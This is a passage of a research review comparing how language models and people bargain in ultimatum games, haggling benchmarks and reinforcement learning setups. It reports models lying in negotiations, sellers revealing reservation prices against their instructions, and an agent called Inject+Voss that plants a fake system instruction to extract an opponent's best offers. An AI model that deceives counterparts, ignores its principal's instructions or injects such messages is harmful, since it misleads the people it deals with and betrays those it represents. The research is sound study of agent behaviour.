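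Responders accepted 93 percent of proposals in English but only 84 percent in Gujarati, although first offers in the two languages were almost identical. No people played the game in Gujarati or Punjabi, so there is no human baseline to show whether these differences reflect the norms of people who speak those languages. The Indian-language games also included an instruction to speak and bargain only in that language and "negotiate accordingly", which the English baseline lacked.

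That instruction can't explain why offers in Punjabi differed from those in Hindi, and the Punjabi offers stayed low when the researchers reworded the Punjabi text or wrote it in its native script. The models may just be worse at Punjabi, where their offers also varied more. When the models haggled over a price instead, language did not significantly affect how they split the surplus.

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) had a program search the web and write a cultural profile of each of six small-scale societies, then told GPT-3.5 to answer as a member of each one. For each split in the ultimatum game, from nothing to everything in steps of 10 percent, they asked 100 times whether the model would offer it and whether it would accept it. Field researchers have run the game in five of the six societies, so the model's answers can be compared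 directly with those of real members.

| Society | Mean offer, people | Mean offer, GPT-3.5 in role | Low offers accepted, people | 20% offers accepted, GPT-3.5 in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 9 of 10 | 42 of 100 |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 12 of 21 | 14 of 100 |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 5 of 5 | 37 of 100 |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | none made | 26 of 100 |
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 2 of 2 | 29 of 100 |

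GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to each split instead of naming one, so its mean offer here is the average of the splits it agreed to make, weighted by how often it agreed. These averages lie within four points of each other, while the human averages span 22. González Bonorino and colleagues see a qualitative resemblance, and the imitation Hadza were the most likely of the five groups to refuse a low offer. But the model refused offers far more often than people did, and the real Aché and Tsimane refused none.

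They suggest that the profiles may reflect how these societies have since grown and become more involved in markets. The dictator game results suggest a simpler explanation, that the yes-or-no format may have confused the model. In 100 answers to each question, the imitation Aché agreed to give nothing 3 times, never agreed to give half, and turned down almost every other split too. A dictator has to choose some split, so these answers can't describe a preference. Without any profile, the model also refused almost every ultimatum offer of half or less, which WEIRD people don't do.

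Small differences between personas are hard to trust. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which gave models demographic and personality traits in dictator games, warns that the models' responses depend too much on specific wording or even punctuation. The survey evidence suggests that models have learned something about many cultures, but these game experiments give little reason to think that naming a culture makes a model bargain by that culture's norms.

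### Character, emotion and internal activity

Telling a model to be greedy has a clearer effect than telling it to act as a Hadza person. In the 2,700 games of *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, six models played greedy, fair or selfless characters and bargained over $10 for up to five rounds. Pairs of fair agents reached agreement in every game. Greedy and selfless agents almost always chose strategies that fitted their character, but the resulting shares were less extreme than the researchers expected. They had expected a greedy proposer, for example, to get at least 70 percent. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences had made the agents more moderate.

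Some of the prompts also told the model to reason about its own or the other side's beliefs, desires and intentions, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. This seemed to bring behaviour closer to human norms, but most of the benefit did not hold up when the researchers allowed for the games not being independent of each other, whereas the effects of character largely did. In October 2026 they corrected an analysis that had included combinations of character and strategy that never occurred. After the correction, agents that act in character match the norms better in nearly all cases. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs for these "human norms" themselves, and defined a fair player as one who gets exactly half. Matching them shows that a model can play the part it was given, not that it bargains as people do.

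Emotions can also change a model's choices. Tak and colleagues induced them either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity. In most of the models they tested, sadness and disgust led to more rejected offers in the ultimatum game, as in human studies. Across their other tasks, prompts often produced exaggerated effects. Models told they were mildly afraid never gambled, because they treated the emotion as a premise for working out the answer. Changing the internal activity had smaller, less reliable effects, but these varied more smoothly with the strength of the change.

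*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* makes a similar comparison with Llama 3.3 70B as the responder. Without intervention, the model accepted offers starting at a little over 30 tokens out of 100. When the researchers told it to be altruistic, it accepted 10 tokens. They also moved the threshold between roughly 10 and 40 tokens by adding worked examples to the prompt and varying how many ended in acceptance.

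They recorded the model's internal activity as it accepted or refused offers and found the direction that best separated acceptances from refusals. Pushing the activity along this direction let them set the threshold at various points between about 30 and 60 tokens. They call the direction altruism, but they had labelled every acceptance altruistic and every refusal non-altruistic, so it may simply be a direction for saying yes.

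When Araujo and Uhlig asked the same model for the minimum offer it would accept, its answers averaged 10 percent. Unlike people, it was apparently stricter when responding to real offers than when stating a minimum, though the prompts also differed. A threshold of 30 percent is similar to a human one, but a sentence in the prompt can lower it to 10 percent. A deployed agent's fairness norm may depend more on whoever writes its instructions than on any population in the training text.

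#### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Asking a model about feelings can change its behaviour. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents built from four models. Each participant saw one player divide 30 points with another, and could then spend between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. Before deciding, they rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were.

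People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people. Their punishment rose sharply between a 15–15 and a 16–14 split, then stayed about as high as the split worsened to 20–10. Price generally mattered less to the models than to people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was expensive. The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the others.

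When Wu and colleagues left out the emotion ratings in a second experiment, both people and models punished less. This shows that asking for the ratings affects the decision, but not that the models feel anything. Asking for a rating of feelings about a split also draws attention to its unfairness, and a model's rating becomes part of the text it continues from.

In a 16–14 split, the other player gets 47 percent, which few people would refuse in an ultimatum game. The models seem to have learned that equal splits are fair without learning how much inequality people tolerate, or how much they will pay to punish it. None of the societies in the field experiments had a norm this strict.

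### One answer, many times

People in the same society disagree about what is acceptable, and models reproduce little of this disagreement. MobLab's *How different AI Chatbots Behave?* summarises a study that collected 50 answers from each of five chatbot families in a set of economic games. The answers clustered much more tightly than people's and leaned further towards fairness. Wu and colleagues also found models more predictable than people when they trained a program to predict punishments from the split, the price and the reported emotions. The program was right about 77 percent of the time for people and between 88 and 99 percent for the models.

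Repeated answers from one model are not a sample of people, so a forecast that treats them as one can be badly wrong even when the average is right. Suppose a firm has $100 to split with each customer. Half of its customers accept $20 or more, and the other half insist on at least $40, so the average minimum is $30. A model simulating these customers accepts $30 or more every time. In the simulation, the firm does best by offering $30, which everyone accepts, and keeping $70. In reality, half the customers refuse that offer, and the firm averages $35 per customer. If it offered $40, every customer would accept and it would keep $60.

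One remedy is to vary the people the model plays. Aher and colleagues did this in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) by changing the names of the proposer and responder. Like people, the largest model they tested nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted 10 percent or less. Smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer. But names carry little information about a person. Abels and colleagues built profiles from individual survey answers, which made responses more varied, but still much less varied than people's.

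Another option is to make the model's choices more random, but this distorts the average. If a model nearly always gives the top answer on a five-point scale, more randomness can only lower its mean. Abels and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the probability p(r) that the model gives to each answer r:

q(r) ∝ p(r)^(1/T) × e^(βr)

A T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β shifts them until the mean returns to its original value. This brought the spread of answers much closer to that of human answers without making the averages less accurate. But setting T requires human answers to other questions, so a firm that wants to know how many customers will refuse an offer of 30 percent would first have to collect some real answers. The method also still can't predict what any particular person will do.

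### Have the models read the answer?

Language models are trained on text about the ultimatum game, probably a lot of it, so a human-like answer may be recalled from that text. If a model offers 40 percent because papers report that people do, its offer is poor evidence of how it will bargain over a used car. But a model can also use the literature to predict how a responder will react, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it worked out its offers, and that knowledge could be useful in a real negotiation.

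Araujo and Uhlig base their judgement that copying played little or no part on their models' written reasons. These are weak evidence because a model can copy something without mentioning it. The wide differences between the six models' average offers support the judgement better, because the averages would have been closer if the models had all repeated the same well-known figure.

The internal evidence is ambiguous. While Llama 3.3 played the responder, its most active features included one for game theory and one that researchers had labelled as descriptions of "participant tasks in research studies". The model evidently represented the game as an experiment, but that doesn't show that it recalled the result.

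Tak and colleagues suggest that sadness and disgust had consistent effects in the ultimatum game because the game is so widely studied. Emotions had less stable effects on judgments about short stories that the researchers had altered to reduce overlap with training data. The models' reliance on recall could explain this difference, but the researchers attribute it to the greater room for interpretation in the altered stories.

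Other results are hard to explain by recall. One of the best-known findings in behavioural economics is that people usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Every model that Tak and colleagues tested did the opposite. A small Qwen model, for example, would pay an average of $7.89 for household items but sell them for $5.17. When GPT-3.5 played as Aché and Tsimane people, it refused most low offers, contrary to field results that have been in print since 2001. The models in the punishment experiment were also less sensitive to price than they should have been if they were repeating the literature.

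Changing the game is a stronger test than examining a model's reasons. In Bin Tareaf's altered game, which rewarded refusal, Qwen3-32B kept to the human habit while R1-Distill followed the new incentives. So models may differ in whose fairness norms they reproduce, and a fixed habit like Qwen3-32B's could come from everyday text about fairness as easily as from economics papers.

An experimenter could separate these two sources by keeping the payoffs and disguising the game. For example, two firms could be owed a joint refund that they lose unless both sign the claim. One firm would propose the division, and the prompt would not mention an experiment, a proposer or a responder. A model that had only memorised the published game should lose its human-like threshold. People would have to play the disguised version too, because a new setting can change what they consider fair, and a shift in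 the model's threshold would mean little without knowing whether the human threshold also shifted.

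## How do AI agents haggle compared with people?

In the ultimatum game, we can look for a bargaining norm only in offers and refusals, but in haggling we can also look at opening offers, the pace of concessions, honesty and tone.

### Who gets the better deal?

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had both students and models negotiate cases from business-school courses. Students in an MBA class at an elite American university bargained with each other in 23 sessions and with GPT-5 in 144. The team also ran more than 25,000 negotiations between models, using 13 chosen from an initial 326. The two sides exchanged messages for up to six rounds, and each had private information about its own preferences and outside option.

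GPT-5 did better than the students when price was the only issue, taking an average of 60.3 percent of the surplus in a property sale, across a balanced sample of 68 deals. In a job negotiation with seven terms, the students, who had just been coached on that kind of case, took 53.8 percent across 40 deals. Their lead is small enough to be chance.

The property result is weaker because the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer. If the facts of the case favour buyers, part of GPT-5's advantage came from its role, and no pairs of students negotiated the same sale for comparison. Both averages also leave out the 7 or 8 percent of sessions that ended without a deal. Still, GPT-5 clearly didn't give in easily. A 60–40 split is well within what people accept in the ultimatum game, so it doesn't suggest that GPT-5 broke a human norm.

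When a deal has several terms, the two sides can increase their joint surplus by trading what each cares about less. A job candidate might accept an early start date in return for a better location. In a job negotiation studied by Zhu and colleagues, pairs of students scored 0.874 on a normalised measure of joint surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.960, two of Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800, and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.754. The researchers then added software that made each model track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round. With this software, no model did significantly worse than the students, and GPT-5's score hardly changed.

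### Similar totals, different trades

Two groups can create the same surplus while bargaining very differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 Americans trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals per game, and either of the other two could accept. Each person played two games and was paid the increase in the value of their chips in one of them.

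The researchers then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and purpose-built programs called Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent infers the other players' values from the swaps they accept and refuse, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain. The table shows how much of the greatest possible total gain each kind of group achieved.

| Colours in the game | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
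|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well, but they proposed different trades. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. Both language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

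The totals don't show this because they don't depend on who gains. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to another player. Trading it to that player adds 70 cents to the total, whatever the owner gets in return. A group of generous traders can therefore reach the same total as a group of careful ones, as long as the chips end up with the players who value them most.

People's preference for even swaps looks like a fairness norm adapted to what players can see. They can count the chips in a trade but don't know what it is worth to the other side, so an even swap equalises the number of chips while the gains may differ. In one game that Qian and colleagues describe, a player gained $1.80 by accepting nine blue chips for nine red ones, and the proposer could not have known this.

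Even swaps could also just be an easy rule to follow. When the participants described their strategies, 112 answers mentioned maximising profit, twice as many as mentioned collaboration. Two smaller models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, offered one chip for one other in roughly 90 percent of their proposals, usually for almost no gain. Judged by the ratio of chips alone, they would seem even fairer than people. Qian and colleagues attribute these offers to a narrow, repetitive way of playing.

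People and models never played in the same group, so we don't know how much GPT-4o would have lost by being generous to people. Qian and colleagues warn that people who learn they are facing a generous model may start bargaining harder.

### Concessions

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models made concessions in a house sale. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues. Both sides know the asking price of $240,000 and the prices of similar houses. The buyer will pay up to $235,000 and the seller will accept $225,000 or more, so the surplus is $10,000. Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models play both sides of the sale, 100 times per model.

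When people bargained with each other, the median price was $230,000, which split the surplus equally even though neither side knew its size. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini had a median price of $225,000, which gives the seller none of the surplus. The seller got 13 percent of the surplus with o4-mini and 35 percent with GPT-4.1-nano. The results were nearly the same when the two sides could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language wasn't responsible for them.

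To describe the path to a deal, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

In this equation, y is the offer at turn x. The tanh function gives the curve an S shape, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The offers centre on d and move by up to 2b in total, while a determines how quickly they move and c determines when. The researchers used the curve to calculate how much of the negotiation each side spent holding firm. Human buyers held firm for 64 percent of it and human sellers for 72 percent, and both made most of their concessions in a short burst. GPT-4.1-mini held firm for 58 percent as a seller but under 1 percent as a buyer, so its offers as a buyer moved steadily throughout.

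These figures are rough, because a typical negotiation lasted five or six turns, which provides very few offers for estimating four numbers per side. Shah and colleagues call d the "anchor", but it is better read as the level around which a side's offers moved than as an opening offer. The human buyers' d was $230,500 and the sellers' was $229,500, and buyers don't normally open above sellers.

For buyers in all four models, that level was $225,000, exactly the seller's reservation price. The buyer wasn't told this figure, but sellers often revealed it early, against their instructions. So the low prices may result less from hard bargaining by the buyers than from these disclosures.

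First offers seem to affect models much as they affect people. Experiments on human negotiation have repeatedly found that the first number mentioned pulls the final price towards it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, when they had models negotiate the purchase of a car. The first price either side proposed predicted the final agreement much better than each side's priorities among the terms did. This similarity is not especially desirable, since an agent that settles near the first number may ignore what its principal wants.

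### Bargaining power

Someone with a good outside option or plenty of time should get a better price. Shah and colleagues varied both in six versions of the house sale. A side with "strong" power had a good alternative and little time pressure, and a side with "weak" power had the reverse. The table gives median prices, in thousands of dollars, from the runs where the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood.

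| Who had power | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

Prices in the first two rows should be higher than in the next two. GPT-4.1-mini's were, but only slightly. GPT-4o-mini's price didn't change, and GPT-4.1-nano's barely did. With o4-mini, a strong seller should have got more than a weak one but got less ($226,300 compared with $235,000).

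Irrelevant details about the house affected GPT-4.1-mini's price more than bargaining power did. When the researchers removed those details, its median price fell to $225,000 in all six versions, a drop of $5,000 to $8,800. No change in bargaining power moved its price by more than $3,800. A firm using such an agent could lose more money from a change in the product description than from a real loss of bargaining power.

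Shah and colleagues conclude that people adapt to the situation while models stick to fixed points. The evidence is fairly strong for the four models they tested, but their human negotiators had played only the original sale, in which neither side had an advantage. The claim about people therefore has to rest on other experiments, such as those in which proposers compete for a single responder and offer nearly everything. The test of the models may also have been too weak, because Shah and colleagues kept measuring prices against the same range of $225,000 to $235,000, although a better outside option would normally change a side's reservation price. The models may have been told they were in a strong position without having much to gain from it.

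### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues tested another kind of advantage, knowing the other side's priorities. A buyer and a seller, both played by Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, warranty and down payment. The researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each term. They gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, and neither experiment included people.

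With Qwen3, when only the seller had a summary of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's result improved considerably and the seller's was worse than when neither side had any information. Information increased the combined result slightly, from 1.096 when neither side had it to 1.148 when both did, on a scale where each side's ideal deal counts as 1. But the side that had the information didn't reliably benefit.

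The model had understood the information. Its written reasoning identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. To find out where things went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues measured two quantities each time a side changed its offer:

- Concession: c = Σ max(0, d × Δ), added up over the terms that the model's reasoning mentioned as important to the other side. Here Δ is the change in the offer on a term, and d is +1 or −1, depending on whether the model believed that the other side wanted more or less of it.
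- Own gain: g = the average of s × Δ over the terms the model itself cared about most, where s is +1 if it wanted more of a term and −1 if it wanted less.

A seller who knows that the buyer cares most about price could cut the price and ask for a larger down payment in the same message, trading a concession for a gain. Qwen3 often made the concession without asking for anything in return, especially as the seller.

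One remedy is a template that makes the model name one thing to give and one to ask for before each offer. This made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient. The planning software in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did improve the joint results of several weaker models. This may be because the software kept a running record of the other side's preferences and set goals for each round, while the template covered only one trade at a time. However, the models and cases also differed.

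A helpful assistant gives way to its user on whatever the user values. It seems plausible that alignment training strengthens this habit and that the model carries it over to an opponent, though Cosentino and colleagues did not test this. Whatever the cause, a model's ability to describe the other side's position well isn't evidence that it will bargain well.

### Warmth and dominance

Researchers on human negotiation distinguish warmth (friendliness and empathy) from dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests), though a negotiator can have both. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) studied these traits in a competition organised from MIT. The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained with each other 180,098 times, over the price of a table in a preliminary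 round and then over a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one of the researchers checked a fifth of the ratings and largely agreed with them.

The next table uses their estimates to compare an agent rated 80 with one rated 20 on the same trait. Results for the first two negotiations are in dollars, and results for the other two are in points. An asterisk marks estimates statistically distinguishable from zero.

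| Negotiation | Average result | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$7* | −$7* | −$1 | +$1 |
| Chair | $28 | +$4* | −$1 | +$4* | +$5* |
| Job | 1,634 | +134* | −40* | +31 | +34* |
| Rental | 1,900 | +271* | −107* | −20 | +12 |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, and agents without a deal scored poorly. They got nothing in the table and chair negotiations and 500 points in the job and rental negotiations. Warm agents also created more joint value in the job and rental negotiations, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers counted only completed deals, so warm agents weren't noticeably better at finding good trades.

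When warm agents did reach a deal, they usually got slightly worse terms. Some of their extra deals were probably with difficult opponents who wouldn't have reached a deal with a colder agent, and such deals lower the average. The worse terms therefore don't necessarily mean that warm agents gave in more.

Dominance had less consistent effects. It helped agents claim more in the chair negotiation and in completed job contracts. Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates show no clear effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four negotiations, although they write that dominance increases the risk of deadlock. Dominant agents had longer conversations and expressed less gratitude.

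Vaccaro and colleagues see this as evidence that human negotiation principles also apply to AI agents. In people, warmth builds trust and makes the other side more willing to share information, although researchers disagree about whether it helps when price is the only issue. One of the competition's agents had instructions to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to claim as much value as it could. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

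The effect is in the same direction as in the human research, but the mechanism may be different. A warm agent might get more deals because its friendliness keeps the other side talking, or because instructions to be kind make it less willing to walk away. The regressions can't distinguish these explanations. Entrants also chose how warm to make their agents, so the warm instructions may have been better in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1 percent or less of the variation in what agents earned.

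The entrants didn't expect warmth to work. After seeing how their agents performed in the preliminary round, those who entered the final made their agents colder and more dominant on average. This may sometimes be the right choice. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

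### Lies, leaks and tricks

Some bluffing is a normal part of haggling, so a lie doesn't always break a bargaining norm. Zhu and colleagues measured how often models lied when bargaining with each other. The rate was 11 percent for Grok 4, 16 percent for Grok 3, 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4's results were competitive despite its low rate, so agents with similar scores can differ greatly in how much the other side should trust them.

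Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23 percent in negotiations with several terms and 50 percent in price haggling. For o4-mini at its high-effort setting, the rates were 6 and 47 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because claims about costs, urgency or rival offers are hard to check, and a seller with only a price to discuss has few other arguments to make.

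Lying brought very little benefit. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a one-unit increase in the gap between two models' lie rates goes with 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, as it probably is, Gemini 3 Pro's extra lies compared with Grok 4's would be worth about one percentage point. A firm would probably lose more than that if a customer caught its agent lying.

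These lie rates come from negotiations between models, so they don't show whether the students were more honest. The house sale allows a rough comparison with people for one kind of lie, inventing an outside offer. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini did this in 7 percent of cases, GPT-4.1-nano in 5 percent and people in 3 percent. People differed more clearly in how they listened. Their main approach was to ask questions and show that they understood the answers about 30 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for each model.

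Models can also reveal too much, like the sellers that gave away their reservation prices. One agent in the MIT competition, Inject+Voss, was designed to exploit this. It sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking for three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one, and saying that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. If the other agent later proposed something worse than its stated best offer, Inject+Voss replied, "how am I supposed to do that?", a question the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 percent on its opponents' ratings of the experience.

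This kind of attack, called prompt injection, has no real human counterpart, because a person would see at once who was asking. Vaccaro and colleagues also class step-by-step reasoning and hiding one's strategy as tactics specific to AI, but these are closer to what people do. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Good human negotiators prepare in the same way, though rarely as often. People also keep their private thoughts out of the conversation without being told to.

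### Which findings may be out of date?

The worst bargaining results mostly come from old or small models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which proposed trades that left them worse off, date from 2024, as does GPT-4o-mini. The house sale used only small models, so it can't support Shah and colleagues' broader claim that models don't become better negotiators as they improve. Zhu and colleagues found large differences between generations, with GPT-4.1 scoring 5 percent for the accuracy of its calculations and GPT-5 scoring 99.6 percent. Accuracy matters because an agent that can't work out what an offer is worth will struggle to make a good one.

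The exact figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may also be out of date, since both models now have several successors. It is harder to tell whether newer models still respond poorly to bargaining power. Zhu and colleagues tested stronger models but did not vary the two sides' power, so their results don't show whether those models would use an advantage. It isn't safe to assume they would, because Qwen3-235B failed to benefit from what it knew, even though it is much larger than GPT-4o-mini and reasons before it answers.

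The finding about warmth could also change with other models. GPT-4o-mini played both sides of every negotiation in the competition, so the results show how one model responds to its own friendliness. A newer opponent that responds more to the terms than the tone might reach the same deals with a rude agent as with a polite one.

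## What does training for payoff do to a negotiator?

Nobody had trained the models in the previous section to bargain well. Payoff training teaches an agent to bargain by rewarding it for the value of its deals. If a model's fairness is only a habit from its training text, payoff training should remove it wherever being fair loses money. But human-like behaviour that can make money, such as refusing a bad offer, should survive.

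### When refusing pays

A responder that wants only money takes any positive offer in a one-off game. But suppose it plays many rounds, each against a new proposer who offers it a share of $10 in whole dollars. Every proposer also wants only money, looks up which offers the responder has accepted and refused, and expects it to continue the same way. Proposers then offer $4 to a responder that refuses anything less and $1 to one that accepts any positive offer, so the first responder earns $3 more a round.

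Building such a record takes time and patience. If proposers keep offering $1 until they have seen ten refusals, the responder gives up $10 and then gains an extra $3 in every later round. The responder comes out ahead if there are at least 14 rounds in total. Let γ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next round. If the rounds continue indefinitely, ten refusals are worth making if γ¹⁰ is more than 1/4, or γ is above about 0.87.

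As in Nowak, Page and Sigmund's model, this works only if proposers check the record and the responder can't escape it. It also fails if everyone knows which round is last.

The $4 in the example is arbitrary. If the record showed that the responder refused anything under $9, a proposer who cared only about money would offer $9, because keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing. A visible record can therefore make a selfish responder tough without making the outcome fair. Something else has to limit the responder's demands, such as proposers who can find another partner or who have their own reputation for toughness.

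### How simple learners arrive at half

An agent doesn't have to work any of this out in advance, because it can discover by trial and error that refusing pays. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe agents that learned to make fair offers this way. The agents use Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table of scores, one for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest score, occasionally tries another at random, and then updates the score of the action it took:

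new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, so an agent with a small α has a long memory. The discount factor γ measures patience, as before.

The review's main example is *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which two players take turns as proposer and responder. The proposer offers 30, 50 or 80 percent, and the responder sets its minimum acceptable offer at one of the same levels. Both see the offer and the minimum from the previous round.

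The players settled on fair offers only when they had both a long memory and patience. When α was 0.1 (long memory) and γ was 0.9 (patience), they mostly ended up offering and demanding half. With the same memory but little patience (γ = 0.1), they settled on 30 percent. When they were patient but forgetful (α and γ both 0.9), play was unstable, and proposers sometimes offered half to responders who would have taken less.

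The players first abandoned whatever led to failed deals. Responders that demanded 80 percent rarely got it, so they stopped demanding it, and proposers then had no reason to offer so much. After about 60,000 rounds, almost every round ended in a deal. After that, a responder that had been accepting 30 percent would sometimes try demanding half. If the proposer raised its offer, both kept earning and the equal split lasted; otherwise, the responder went back to accepting 30 percent.

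Patience can determine whether a responder gains by refusing a low offer. For a player who is always the responder and has a γ of 0.9, receiving 30 percent in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, while refusing once and then receiving half in every round is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With a γ of 0.1, the same two futures are worth 0.33 and 0.06, so the responder wouldn't refuse even if it were certain that the proposer would give in.

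The review concludes that the players' own incentives are enough to produce fairness, without outside factors such as reputation. This is true only in a narrow sense. The same two players met for 100 million rounds before the researchers measured the outcome, and each could see the other's last minimum, so in effect each had a perfect one-round record of its only partner.

The players also don't seem to be attracted to equality itself. Half was the only option between 30 and 80 percent, and when Zheng and colleagues raised the low offer to 45 percent, the players settled on it about as often as on half. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives similar agents a separate reward for fairness, so their fairness can't show that payoff alone is enough to produce it.

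### Five models in a tournament

Language models don't start from random play, and they bargain in words over sums that neither side fully knows. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a game with these features in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* and used it to test and train models.

A buyer and a seller negotiate over a product from an Amazon or Craigslist listing, and each has a private reservation price. The seller names a price first, and the two sides take turns for up to ten rounds. They can write anything in their messages, but only a separate, formal offer is binding, so a program can record every concession exactly. In some cases the buyer's reservation price is below the seller's, so both sides should leave without a deal.

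Five models each played both roles, against one another and against copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, making 15,000 negotiations in all. The table covers only the 400 listings that allowed a profitable deal. DeepSeek's deal rates are derived from the researchers' combined scores.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals as seller |
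|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share as both buyer and seller, and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at an average of 3.04 times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55 percent of its remaining margin each round. A seller with a $100 reservation price that followed these averages would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

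Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination. A seller that starts high and lowers its price in steps finds out how much each buyer will pay, and charges stubborn buyers less than compliant ones. As a seller, o3 got 68 percent of the surplus when the buyer was a copy of itself and 88 percent when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up 67 percent of its remaining bargaining room each round and finished its talks soonest, yet it reached the fewest deals. Warm agents reached more deals in the MIT competition, but this doesn't contradict Flash's result, because an agent can be warm without conceding quickly on price.

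The tournament included only five models, too few to show that high openings caused o3's success. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well with an ordinary opening and slow concessions, although it closed the fewest deals of any seller. The instructions also advised every model to open aggressively and make progressively smaller concessions, so the tournament partly measures how well each model followed good advice.

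Flash accepted 12 percent from o3, a share that students would often refuse in an ultimatum game. But Flash didn't have o3's reservation price, so it couldn't calculate how small its share was. Its acceptance suggests weak bargaining but is little evidence of its fairness norms.

Some models also accepted deals that lost money. When no profitable deal was possible and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its reservation price in 11.5 percent of cases and Flash in 9.5 percent. When o3 was the seller, it never sold below its reservation price.

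### Imitation, then reward

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate selected negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 had bargained with itself. In the second, they bargained against GPT-4.1 and were trained on the results with reinforcement learning. A model attempted the same negotiation eight times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the attempts that scored above their average.

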